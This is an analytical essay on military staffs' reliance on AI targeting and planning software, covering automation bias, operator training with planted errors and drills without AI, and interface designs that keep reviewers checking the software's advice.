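War on the Rocks warns about staffs that lose the habit of planning by hand. It also argues that any force facing a capable enemy should expect its data to get worse during the fighting. A complete failure is obvious, but if only some reports stop arriving, the map may still look normal while showing where units were two hours ago.

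Staffs without AI also suffer when communications fail. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its headquarters only through a neighbour's radio. A fair test would cut communications for both kinds of staff, since people planning by hand need reports too. The AI staff might do better if its software ran on computers in the command post. Pfaff recommends relying on local resources, which saves bandwidth and reduces the signals an enemy can detect. But planners using local software still wouldn't learn from it that a bridge fell an hour ago if the report never reached the software.

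A trial like DASH-3 could measure dependence by adding a group of crews who had used the software for months and then lost it halfway through the hour. If 48% of their plans were still valid, the same as for crews who had never had the software, they would have lost only its help. If only 30% were valid, they would be worse off than those crews, and the army would have a strong reason to hold regular drills without AI.

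### Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff wants armies to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits the situation. He proposes three measures:

- **Representational fit** is how well the system shows what is happening. The picture should be accurate and current, with enough detail to be useful, and it should make clear what the system is unsure about.
- **Inferential fit** is how well it helps people find plausible explanations. In Pfaff's example, armoured vehicles are unusually far apart. They could be a feint or could be protecting something valuable, and a good system would help the staff look for evidence of each.
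- **Adaptive fit** is how well decisions improve as results come in. It covers the quality of the decisions, how the system responds to feedback, and whether the staff reconsider their options and goals.

A staff would score these repeatedly and watch the trend. Some scores would be hard to obtain in a war. For example, Pfaff suggests measuring how many real anomalies the system misses, but a headquarters rarely has a full list of what it missed. People would also rate how plausible the system's explanations are. If those ratings rise, the system may have improved, or the people rating it may have come to think like it.

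A case from the 18th Airborne Corps shows how adaptive fit might work. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed. Although it still worked, they told the developers, who improved it for different weather conditions. The corps therefore did well on one part of adaptive fit, responding to feedback, which depended on soldiers knowing the algorithm well enough to notice the decline and having developers they could talk to. The other two parts are unknown, because Probasco doesn't report whether targeting decisions improved as a result or whether the staff changed their own methods while they waited, for example by using radar images in bad weather.

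Ukraine was a harder test. Its forces received a basic version of Maven after Russia's invasion in 2022, with mixed results, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to cause the system trouble, and US officials told Bloomberg that its accuracy in desert terrain could fall below 30%. A software fix for decoys may not last as long as one for snow, because an enemy who sees that a decoy no longer works can build a different one.

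Suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy every T days, and developers need d days to correct the software each time. If d is less than T, the software is up to date for this share of the time:

1 − d/T

If the enemy introduces a new decoy every 30 days and each software fix takes 10 days, the software is up to date two thirds of the time. If each fix takes 30 days or more, the software is always out of date. The 18th Airborne's development cycle lasted 90 days, so corrections that had to wait for the end of a cycle could easily arrive too late, though the soldiers and developers Probasco describes may have worked faster.

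People can often react before the software is corrected. On the day a unit finds the first decoy, its commander can require a second source of evidence for every similar target, even if the software correction is weeks away. This will slow the strikes, and the order will help only if it reaches the other units before they attack the same kind of decoy.

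## What training keeps operators effective?

Training has to prepare operators to notice when the software is wrong, as well as to work with it on the many days when it is right. For example, someone in the unit has to recognise the first decoy before a commander can order a second look at every suspected one. In 2006, after the Patriot shoot-downs, Hawley and colleagues wrote a report for the Army Research Laboratory on how to provide such training. They drew on published research and on watching crews train, but didn't test their proposals. The report is about air defence, but target reviewers and planning staffs also face the problems it describes.

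Hawley and colleagues concluded that automation changes what operators must learn and often makes their preparation more demanding. Someone who reviews launcher alerts still has to be able to recognise a launcher to check the software's label. They also have to know where the software tends to make mistakes and what to do when it does. Approving correct labels all day gives them little practice in these skills.

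Hawley and colleagues divide training into two stages. Crews first develop routine expertise by practising the normal job with working equipment until they do it reliably. They then develop adaptive expertise by training for events that routine drills don't cover, including wrong advice from their own system. Routine expertise comes first because operators need to know what a normal radar track looks like to notice an odd one.

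The report also lists six problems that its authors could not solve:

- whether people can learn the job on automated equipment, or must first learn it with less automation
- how long training should take, and how soon people should move to other jobs
- how to teach people when to trust a system that is usually right
- how to train crews as teams, since skilled individuals don't automatically work well together
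- how to make people adaptable when much military training rewards following the drill
- how to keep a unit alert to its own possible failures year after year, a state the report calls mindfulness

The Army has the most trouble giving operators enough time to practise. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. An American officer could qualify to run a Patriot control station after about eight months. Even practising full-time at 40 hours a week, the officer would get only about 1,400 hours. Israeli officers needed at least 31 months to qualify for the same job, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months to qualify for theirs. These longer periods include ordinary duty in a unit. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either length is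 right, and they give no figures on whether Israeli crews made fewer mistakes.

### Learning the task unaided first

An analyst who starts without the software has to find the truck, decide what it is and then learn whether that was right. This teaches the cues the analyst will later need to check the software's labels, but it can be hard to arrange on automated equipment. Beginners on a manual system can move gradually from easy situations to difficult ones, whereas Hawley and colleagues point out that beginners on an automated system often either watch the machine handle a case or, when it fails, face a hard case alone. Trainers may therefore need a simulator with the aids switched off, or just old drone footage without labels.

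The evidence for starting unaided comes mainly from the pupils and programmers who learned less when AI did part of their work from the start. A laboratory experiment gives some reason not to expect too much from starting this way. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had 23 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand before they worked with an automated aid that diagnosed faults for them. On the next day of the experiment, 74% of them followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid.

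Every student had the same four hours of manual practice, so we can't tell how many would have followed the diagnosis without that practice. But it clearly didn't protect most of them.

Training operators without AI first takes school time and requires instructors who still have the skill. An army could limit the time by teaching only the parts of the job that involve judgement this way. For example, a planner can learn to doubt a depot's fuel figures without spending months copying them into a spreadsheet.

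### Five planted errors a day

In the earlier example with the improved software, a reviewer makes 100 approvals a day, of which an average of 0.2 are wrong. The errors are spread over ten kinds, and only a fifth of them are ever discovered, so the reviewer waits an average of 10 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 250 days to find out about an error of a given kind. Suppose trainers add five wrong nominations a day, spread evenly over the ten kinds, and reveal them at the end of each shift. The reviewer then sees each kind every two days, or 90 times in a 180-day tour. That is probably more than anyone needs. With one planted error a day, the reviewer would still see each kind 18 times.

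Bahner and colleagues warned all the students in their experiment that an aid for detecting faults could fail, and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

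These percentages correspond to about 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the students who had only heard the warning had by then experienced a failure too, and they did almost as well as the others.

The practice helped only with missed alarms. It didn't make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, and they accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often as everyone else. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which the aid gave students wrong diagnoses during training. These students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when no alarm had sounded.

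If a unit's training exercises plant only cranes mislabelled as launchers, its reviewers may become good at catching those cranes but no better at finding launchers the software missed. Trainers should also plant unflagged launchers, though they can't plant kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet.

About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They needed to understand the life-support system better, so telling them to check more would have been useless.

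It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, because the test took 100 minutes and a tour takes months. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed. They found a failure influenced people more than a period of reliable operation did, which suggests that a few planted errors could offset many correct recommendations. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This is compatible with Bahner and colleagues' results if training reduces some errors without eliminating them, which would still benefit an army.

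Planted errors could also make reviewers too suspicious. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of wrong nominations and 10% of correct ones. With five planted errors among 100 correct nominations, the reviewer catches four errors and rejects ten correct nominations, or 2.5 for each error caught. In ordinary work with the better software, only 0.2 nominations a day are wrong, so the same reviewer catches 0.16 errors a day and still rejects about ten correct nominations, or roughly 62 for each error caught.

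This may be acceptable if a rejection only means looking at one more image, but if it means letting a launcher drive away, the reviewer needs a higher threshold for rejecting in ordinary work than in training. Trainers should therefore tell reviewers the real error rate and score them on wrong rejections as well as missed errors. They also need a reliable way to remove every planted target before it reaches a commander, which is easier with a separate training copy of the software.

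### Days without AI

Regular drills without AI let people practise skills that the software normally makes unnecessary, and show the commander how much skill is left. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Army research psychologist Michael Hay compares these drills to navigation training, where units already practise with map and compass in case GPS fails. He wants units to practise in the same way for AI that is unavailable, wrong or manipulated by an enemy.

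Training with the software switched off prepares operators only for AI outages, which are the easiest failure to notice. A unit that trains only this way may learn to handle outages well but still be easy to deceive.

The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they regularly worked without AI, which is a reason for caution about simple drills. The study couldn't establish why the rate fell, but doctors seldom find out about growths they missed, and practice without that feedback may not maintain a skill. A drill using old footage can give operators the right answers within minutes.

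The airline pilots struggled mainly with the thinking that manual flight requires, so drills should concentrate on thinking. A suitable drill for a planning staff would be to estimate the fuel, predict where the convoy will be at noon and work out which report must be wrong. These skills matter much more than drawing symbols neatly on a paper map.

Drills without the software reduce output. If a reviewer handles 100 nominations a day with the software and 30 without it, working unaided one day in 20 reduces output by 70 nominations out of 2,000, or 3.5%. Most units could accept that in peacetime. During a campaign, they may manage only an hour of practice a week on old footage.

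Some exercises already restrict what staffs can use. I Corps, an Army headquarters in Washington State, recently held its first Operation Courage Lethality. *LANPAC 2026* (Lacdan, 2026) describes it as a test of coordinated attacks by units that had to limit their digital footprint. Limiting a digital footprint doesn't necessarily mean working without AI, but organisers could use such an exercise to take AI away from some staffs and compare their plans with those of staffs that kept it.

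### Surprises that stay surprising

In a scenario with an unannounced surprise, trainees have to notice that something is wrong, find an explanation and change their method. Adaptive expertise requires this kind of practice, which the Defense Science Board recommended after the Patriot accidents. The Navy had reached a similar conclusion about Aegis after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Hawley and colleagues report that more than ten years of research led the Navy to recommend training whole teams as well as individuals in adaptive decision-making.

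Training needs to go beyond reproducing the accidents of 2003, because the next failure will probably be different. Hawley and colleagues cite the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who observed that an abnormal event becomes routine once trainers add it to the syllabus. If every Patriot class sees a Tornado that looks like an anti-radiation missile, crews will learn to recognise that one trap. Instructors can reduce this problem by varying the cause of the apparent missile track, which might be a failed IFF unit one week, interference the next, and a real missile the week after.

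Trainees also learn the scenarios themselves. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a group begins to "game" a scenario after about three uses. At that rate, a crew that trains once a week would need about 17 new scenarios a year. Whoever writes them has to understand the tactics, the software and how people learn. The report warns that experience in the job alone doesn't make someone a good instructor.

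Armies also tend to make training too safe. In the usual "crawl, walk, run" method, trainees move in small steps and instructors steer them away from mistakes. Hawley and colleagues argue that people who never get a hard case wrong don't develop the mental models they need to solve problems. Crews also need close supervision and useful feedback when they work through difficult scenarios, but much of the unit training the researchers watched was closer to "free play", with neither.

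### Comparing the first judgement, the advice and the truth

An *after-action review* is a structured discussion, after an exercise or operation, of what was meant to happen, what happened and why. When AI has given advice, the group needs to know what the reviewer thought before seeing it, as well as whether the final decision was correct.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Truth | What to discuss |
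|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | Launcher | Launcher | Crane | Why the reviewer gave up a correct judgement |
| Launcher | Launcher | Launcher | Crane | Which feature fooled both of them |
| Crane | Launcher | Crane | Launcher | Why the reviewer rejected a good correction |
| Launcher | Crane | Launcher | Launcher | How the reviewer knew, or whether it was luck |

In each of the top two rows, the reviewer approved a crane as a launcher, so an ordinary review would record the same mistake twice. But training meant for one reviewer could make the other worse. The reviewer who gave up a correct judgement needs to learn when to resist the software's advice, while the one who agreed with the software from the start needs to get better at recognising cranes.

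Hawley and colleagues cite research in which proper feedback was critical to making air-defence decisions more accurate. They say trainees have to hear why a decision was right or wrong, and that replaying events is not enough. This supports careful reviews in general, but it doesn't show how much recording the first judgement helps.

A review should also cover the crew's conversation. Hay describes NASA experiments with flight crews who used either paper checklists or electronic ones that gave automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic version followed them more often and talked less before acting. In a targeting cell, someone may have had doubts about the truck and kept quiet because the answer on the screen seemed final. Airline courses in *crew resource management* teach crews to speak up and share out work, and Hawley and colleagues recommend this training for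 air defence.

They also want armies to learn from near misses, as air traffic controllers and nuclear submarine crews do. If a reviewer mistakenly approves a strike on a crane and the strike is cancelled because of fog, nobody dies and the unit may see nothing to discuss, even though it has found an error it can learn from.

The main drawback of recording a first judgement is the time it takes. If each one takes ten seconds, 100 nominations a day would add about 17 minutes. To save time, a unit could record first judgements only during exercises, where it also knows the correct answers, or for a random sample of ordinary cases.

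### After an update

When software changes, operators need to know which old habits have become unsafe. In the earlier example, an update corrected the errors near quarries and introduced new ones in railway yards. A short refresher could show analysts 20 railway-yard vehicles that the old version labelled correctly and the new one mislabels. At three minutes each, that would take an hour. If analysts were told only that the new version is "more accurate", which is true, they wouldn't know to check its labels in railway yards.

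Hawley and colleagues, summarising research on such training, write that operators need to know how reliable the system is, what causes its failures and how the circumstances of use affect them. They also cite experiments by Christopher Wickens and others, which suggest that people can manage imperfect automation if they know what kinds of failure to expect and what causes them.

The evidence on updates is weaker. The online workers who used the AI Marvin recovered after an update, but they had immediate feedback on every object. A one-hour refresher would be meant to give analysts the same experience. It's reasonable to expect that to help, but we can't estimate how much from the workers' results.

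Trainers have to change the errors they plant when the software changes. If they keep planting mistakes near quarries after developers have fixed the software's errors there, reviewers will go on checking quarries and see no reason to check railway yards. A unit whose software changes every month would have to revise its exercises just as often, so it may do better to postpone minor updates and install them together.

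### Is a general AI course enough?

A general course can cheaply teach thousands of people that AI makes mistakes, that a fluent answer may be false, and that they remain responsible for their decisions. These lessons are useful, particularly for staff who use a chatbot to draft documents, but the evidence that such a course protects against automation bias is poor.

The best evidence again comes from Bahner and colleagues, who told all their students that the aid could fail. Of the students who had only this warning, 80% missed the first fault that raised no alarm. Among the West Point cadets and civilians, knowing more about AI didn't predict fewer errors. A course on how neural networks work may not teach an analyst anything about quarries.

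Soldiers seem to consider a poor understanding of their own system a greater threat to a mission than automation bias. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and had them rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9 out of 8, while automation bias ranked near the bottom at 3.0.

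The soldiers ranked automation bias low, and most thought the Army had stressed its dangers so heavily that crews would no longer simply give in to the system. But highly experienced soldiers warned that people could still rely on it too much in other ways, and the warrant officers, who specialise in the system, ranked the problem higher than others did. Some soldiers may also have ranked it low because they didn't notice their own reliance on the system. The rankings are opinions from a small group, and the interviews didn't measure anyone's errors.

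Many of the soldiers had taught themselves how Patriot works, often on deployment, when they had time with the equipment. Official training still focused on procedures. Drzymala and colleagues make seven recommendations, none of which they tested. One is to teach operators why the system does something as well as which setting to change. Another is for crews to talk through scenarios away from the console to trace the "third and fourth order effects" of an action.

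Others have reached similar views about AI. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* accepts that all military staff need basic AI literacy but calls for separate training for each role. The company sells AI to the Pentagon, so it benefits when the Pentagon spends more on AI. In *System Literacy* (2026), Bakx, a Dutch air force officer, argues that people now work with many AI outputs instead of one machine with visible limits. If she is right, a course on a single program may also be too narrow, since an analyst needs to know which outputs come from the same data.

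### Which skills have to survive?

No army can keep every manual skill in practice. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that the US Army draw a "competence line" that sets out which tasks should go to machines, which should combine people and machines, and which skills soldiers must keep without machine help. Commanders would then train and assess soldiers accordingly.

In the bridge example, software could collect the depots' fuel reports. To work out whether a convoy will arrive on time, the software might do the sums while a planner questions the assumptions. The planner should still be able to make a rough fuel estimate by hand, because an estimate accurate to within 20% is enough to catch a figure that is wrong by a factor of three. Similarly, a target reviewer should be able to recognise common vehicles in an unlabelled image and weigh the expected harm to civilians,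 though neither person needs to work as fast as the software.

The Army office that writes doctrine, the official guidance on how the Army fights, gives a practical reason to preserve people's ability to check AI's work. The office has begun to use language models as assistants. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* quotes an official who compares such a tool to "a resourceful and motivated young officer". DefenseScoop reports that people will review every line the models produce, which depends on having staff who "know their business". A real young officer who receives corrections may become the expert who reviews the next generation's work. If the model writes all the first drafts, the office will have to develop that expertise another way.

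Reid gives commanders much of the responsibility for deciding which skills their units should practise. They know their unit's work best, but their incentives may be too short-term. A commander who leaves after two years gains little from making captains practise a skill they will need as colonels. An army could set minimum requirements for the skills that careers depend on and let commanders add others.

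Whoever approves a recommendation should know enough to recognise a bad one, but the ability to run the whole process by hand and teach it to others could be left to a few specialists. In Army aviation, warrant officers remain expert pilots throughout their careers, while commissioned officers move on to staff jobs and command. Hawley and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for air-defence operators. A career as an expert target reviewer would solve much of the problem of time, but the Army would have to promote reviewers without moving them to another job.

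### Three scores instead of one

A test with the software running normally is a poor measure of whether a reviewer could work without it or catch its mistakes. A better test measures how well reviewers classify vehicles without advice, with the software's ordinary advice, and with wrong advice. The cases should be equally difficult, and the wrong advice should be mixed with plenty of right advice so that reviewers don't know when to expect it.

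Suppose two reviewers take the test with software that is right 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Correct without advice | Correct with ordinary advice | Correct when the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer D** | 80% | 92% | 74% |
| **Reviewer E** | 60% | 92% | 20% |

An ordinary exercise would rate D and E as equals. E accepts nearly all of the software's advice, which works well while the software is good. D gets 94% of decisions right when the advice is correct and 74% when it is wrong. With advice that is correct 90% of the time, D's overall score is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 74% = 92%.

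Now suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy and the software's accuracy falls to 60%. If both reviewers respond to right and wrong advice as they did before, D scores 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 74 = 86%, and E scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68%. The commander would see this difference in the wrong-advice scores months before the decoy appears. Without those scores, the commander would learn of it only from the strikes that follow the decoy's appearance.

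Repeating the test shows how operators are changing. Experienced analysts may be losing skill if their unaided scores fall, and recruits aren't acquiring it if theirs never rise. A reviewer whose unaided score holds steady while their score with wrong advice drops may have become too trusting of the software or may have an outdated mental model of it. Anyone who does worse with ordinary advice than without it is probably accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

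One person's score on 20 cases of wrong advice is imprecise, as it is with the monthly planted errors, so a low score should lead to more practice, not dismissal.

A reviewer may do far better when rested and in a quiet classroom than at the end of a night shift. Hay says nobody yet knows the full extent of automation bias in Army units under the stress of combat. He wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, large ranges where units fight realistic mock battles, and to vary stress, fatigue and tempo. For example, researchers could compare a unit that has slept with one that hasn't.

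### What the rules require and what armies teach

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* says that people who use or approve the use of military AI should be trained well enough to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that suit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The United States launched the declaration in 2023, and dozens of governments have endorsed it. It isn't legally binding. It also doesn't specify hours of training or require a test, so a government could claim to comply after providing very little training.

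The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is more specific and is binding within the department. It requires training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand how a system's autonomy works in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it can apply to software inside a weapon that points out targets to an operator. It doesn't clearly apply to a separate program like Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire at them. So a reviewer who approves Maven's recommendations may not be covered by the training requirement, even though they may influence more strikes than a Patriot operator does.

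The US Army is still building courses as the software arrives. An Army official told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the Army was sending Maven systems to its Command and General Staff College so that captains and majors could get used to them. He said the Army was "rapidly trying to build classes" before units received their new command software. The software was due to reach everybody in some form within 30 months.

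Most of these captains and majors learned staff work before they had such tools, which is the order that Hawley and colleagues' first problem suggests may be necessary. The lieutenants who follow them may not learn in that order. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* describes a way of combining people with AI that staff at the more senior US Army War College have tried in the classroom and in strategic wargames. The approach favours deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, over purely generative ones, partly to limit "cognitive atrophy". An officer can at least retrace what a deterministic program did, which makes it easier to teach with.

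The Army is still working out how to train people for this. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* lists topics on which the Army's personnel staff and others want research, including how the Army must redesign the way it develops leaders so that they excel at working with machines.

*Speed to Fielding Is Not Speed to Combat Power*, a War on the Rocks article by a former air-defence soldier, proposes that every new system meet a limit on "time to proficiency", the number of days an operator needs to learn to use it effectively under realistic conditions. The limit is meant to make training harder to neglect. The writer now works for Leonardo DRS, a defence contractor, and discloses that the company has a commercial interest in how the government writes requirements. He expects reformers to object that another requirement will slow purchases. He answers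 that a system hasn't really arrived until the unit can use it, and that the current schedule leaves out this delay because it ends at delivery.

The proposal would give suppliers a reason to care about training, but its effect depends largely on how the Pentagon defines "proficiency". If an operator only has to score well with the software running, the quickest way to meet the limit is to build software that does everything and needs only the operator's approval. Reviewer E would qualify under that test in a few days. Requiring operators to also pass without advice and with wrong advice would force the supplier to build software that people can learn to check.

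## What interface design keeps operators thinking and learning?

A supplier that had to build checkable software would need to know which screen designs help people check it. Researchers have tried many designs, mostly on online workers, students and doctors. A design can change how accurate people's decisions are today, how long they take, and what people can do later without the AI. Few experiments measured all three, and a design that improves one can have no effect on another.

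### Answering before the advice appears

*Cognitive forcing* designs make it harder to accept advice without thinking about it. The idea came from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" among the early examples in those fields.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others, depending on the design, had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

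When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, workers who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for workers who used a forcing design. The three forcing designs did about equally well. Even with them, workers found the right ingredient in only 27% of these cases, while workers who had no AI found it in 49%.

Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. If people did better when the AI was wrong and no better in total, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%:

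- without forcing: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72
- with forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67

The 8 is the percentage of correct picks without forcing when the AI was wrong. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing adds 19 points to accuracy when the AI is wrong and subtracts 5 when it is right. It therefore improves total accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 5/24 of the time, or about 21%, and few armies would keep a system that is wrong that often. With software that is wrong 2% of the time, forcing would be worthwhile only if following a wrong label did about 13 times as much damage as rejecting a right one, which might be true of a strike near houses.

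Later research supports the idea that order matters, but forcing designs don't always work. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one study, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, answering first had mixed effects on doctors, who either clung to their first judgement or came to trust the AI too much, depending on whether it agreed with them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

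### Evidence without a verdict

These experiments measured only decisions. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) also measured learning. Volunteers and online workers decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on a fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times, first to test what participants already knew, then with help, and finally to test what they had learned.

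The researchers scored improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

improvement = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who went from 50% to 67% would score 0.17 / 0.5 = 0.34. If their percentage fell, the researchers divided the change by the first percentage instead. Each design had its own experiment, so the table gives in brackets each experiment's result for people who were only told "Correct" or "Not quite".

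| Help from the AI | Improvement while helped | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation and explanation immediately** | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| **Own answer, then recommendation and explanation** | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| **Explanation without a recommendation** | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three designs helped people at the time, but people learned measurably only from the explanation without a recommendation. A repeat with new participants gave the same result. Answering first apparently wasn't enough, perhaps because people then just accepted or rejected the recommendation. With only an explanation, they had to work out which meal it favoured. This fits the school experiment, where a tutor that gave hints avoided most of the harm caused by an ordinary chatbot.

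The simulated AI in these experiments was always right, so they don't show what people would learn from a misleading explanation. The typical session also took only six minutes, and the experiments included no later test. But Gajos and Mamykina describe similar evidence from navigation. People who saw their position on a map, but no turn arrows, found their way as well as people who had arrows, and learned more about the route and its surroundings.

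For the suspected launcher, the software could outline the truck's axles and the long tube on its back without displaying the word "launcher". The analyst would have to decide what the vehicle is. The software would still influence that decision by selecting which features to outline, and it would outline nothing on a launcher it had missed.

Designers can also leave part of the problem unsolved. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when given partial solutions than when given no explanation, and less likely still when given complete solutions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 American graduates had to put six objects in order using logical clues. Two thirds of them could give up a few points to have an AI reveal where one object belonged. Everyone took a test without AI before and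 afterwards. Between the tests, correct placements per minute rose by 1.95 for the group without AI, 1.66 for those whose help took more points, and 1.32 for those whose help took fewer.

The differences between these groups are only weak evidence that easy access to help slows learning, and all three groups were equally accurate in the final test. Participants who worked longer before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers allowed for how long participants worked before asking, the number of requests made no clear difference. Independent effort may build skill, or more motivated people may both try harder and learn faster.

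### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

An explanation may persuade a reviewer to accept more advice, right or wrong, without helping them tell which is which. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 experienced tutors and non-tutors used help from GPT-4 to judge whether tutors had praised pupils appropriately. Written reasons made participants less likely to reject right advice but more likely to accept wrong advice, which fits this pattern. Highlighting the relevant words did not increase reliance on wrong advice.

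*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Participants answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI's answer alone** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
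| **Predicted probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| **An expert's explanation** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| **A language model's explanation** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The group that saw these explanations was also the only one to outperform the AI working alone. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

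Whether an explanation helps may depend on how easily people can check it. In an admission test, everything needed to check an argument is on the page. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. By that standard, if an AI labels an object in an image as a launcher, "four axles and a long tube" is a better explanation than "consistent with known enemy activity", because an analyst can look for the axles and tube in the image, while checking for a match with enemy activity could take hours.

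More detail in an AI's explanation can help or hurt. Romeo and Conti describe a study of psychiatrists in which very simple explanations were particularly misleading when the AI was wrong, and another study in which complex explanations overloaded people. Li (2025) reports in *From Text to Trust* that a language model's analysis of every factor in a decision did not significantly help people, whether they saw the factors one at a time or all at once. People relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw only the analyses that an algorithm selected for each decision. The extra detail that made Israeli personnel less wary of AI may have helped or hurt them.

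A *contrastive* explanation gives the reason for one answer over another, such as why the truck is a launcher and not a crane. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) contrasts the AI's answer with the one a person is likely to give, and reports that this can improve people's decision-making skills. An analyst who tends to mistake cranes for launchers would see what distinguishes the two, which is what they need to learn.

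On-screen reminders are easier to add than explanations. Romeo and Conti review a study of hiring decisions in which telling people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. A banner saying "You are responsible for this decision" may therefore do more to protect headquarters from blame than to protect people near a possible target.

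### Showing uncertainty

Results are mixed on whether confidence scores help a reviewer decide which labels to doubt. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in an AI. In the experiment with meals, Buçinca and colleagues added a note whenever the AI's confidence was low, and it made no significant difference. In the admission-test study, people who saw probabilities corrected more wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer, but they also rejected more right ones, so they did no better overall.

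A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the software is right. If software marks 100 trucks as "90% launcher", about 90 should turn out to be launchers. A new decoy can make the scores too high, because the software may give a plywood copy the same 90% as a real launcher. A unit that later checks what the vehicles were could display the results beside the score: "Of 40 vehicles marked 90% near quarries and later checked, 31 were launchers." That is about 78%, which gives an analyst a specific reason to take a second look at vehicles marked near quarries.

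Showing operators several possible interpretations may be more useful than showing them a single number. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) sketches a screen for an officer guarding a camp. The software detects people moving to the east and rates "playing" and "running" about equally likely and "digging" somewhat less likely. With more information, the officer realises that they are children playing. The officer can also postpone a decision until more information arrives. This is a design proposal, not an experiment, but it shows an advantage of naming the alternatives. An officer who sees "digging" and "playing" on the screen knows what to look for, which would not be clear from a score such as "threat: 40%".

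### Handing work back and letting people steer

Designers can also change who does which task during a shift. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people flew a simulated aircraft while automation managed the engines. The researchers gave the engine task back to some participants for ten minutes, then automated it again. Those participants then detected more automation failures than participants who never got the task back. The experiment measured how well people monitored the automation, but it didn't test whether they kept their skills over months.

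A targeting cell could do something similar during ordinary work, rather than in a drill, by hiding the software's labels on ten vehicles in every shift. The analyst would judge the ten without help, then compare the answers with the labels and any later evidence.

It would be safer to hand work back to people when things are quiet than when they are overloaded. In the simulation by Maathuis and Cools, when the person's workload passes a safety threshold, the AI loses authority and tasks arrive more slowly. In a real battle, the enemy partly decides how fast tasks arrive, so the overloaded person might get more work. The simulation can't show this problem because its equation makes workload fall as people do more by hand.

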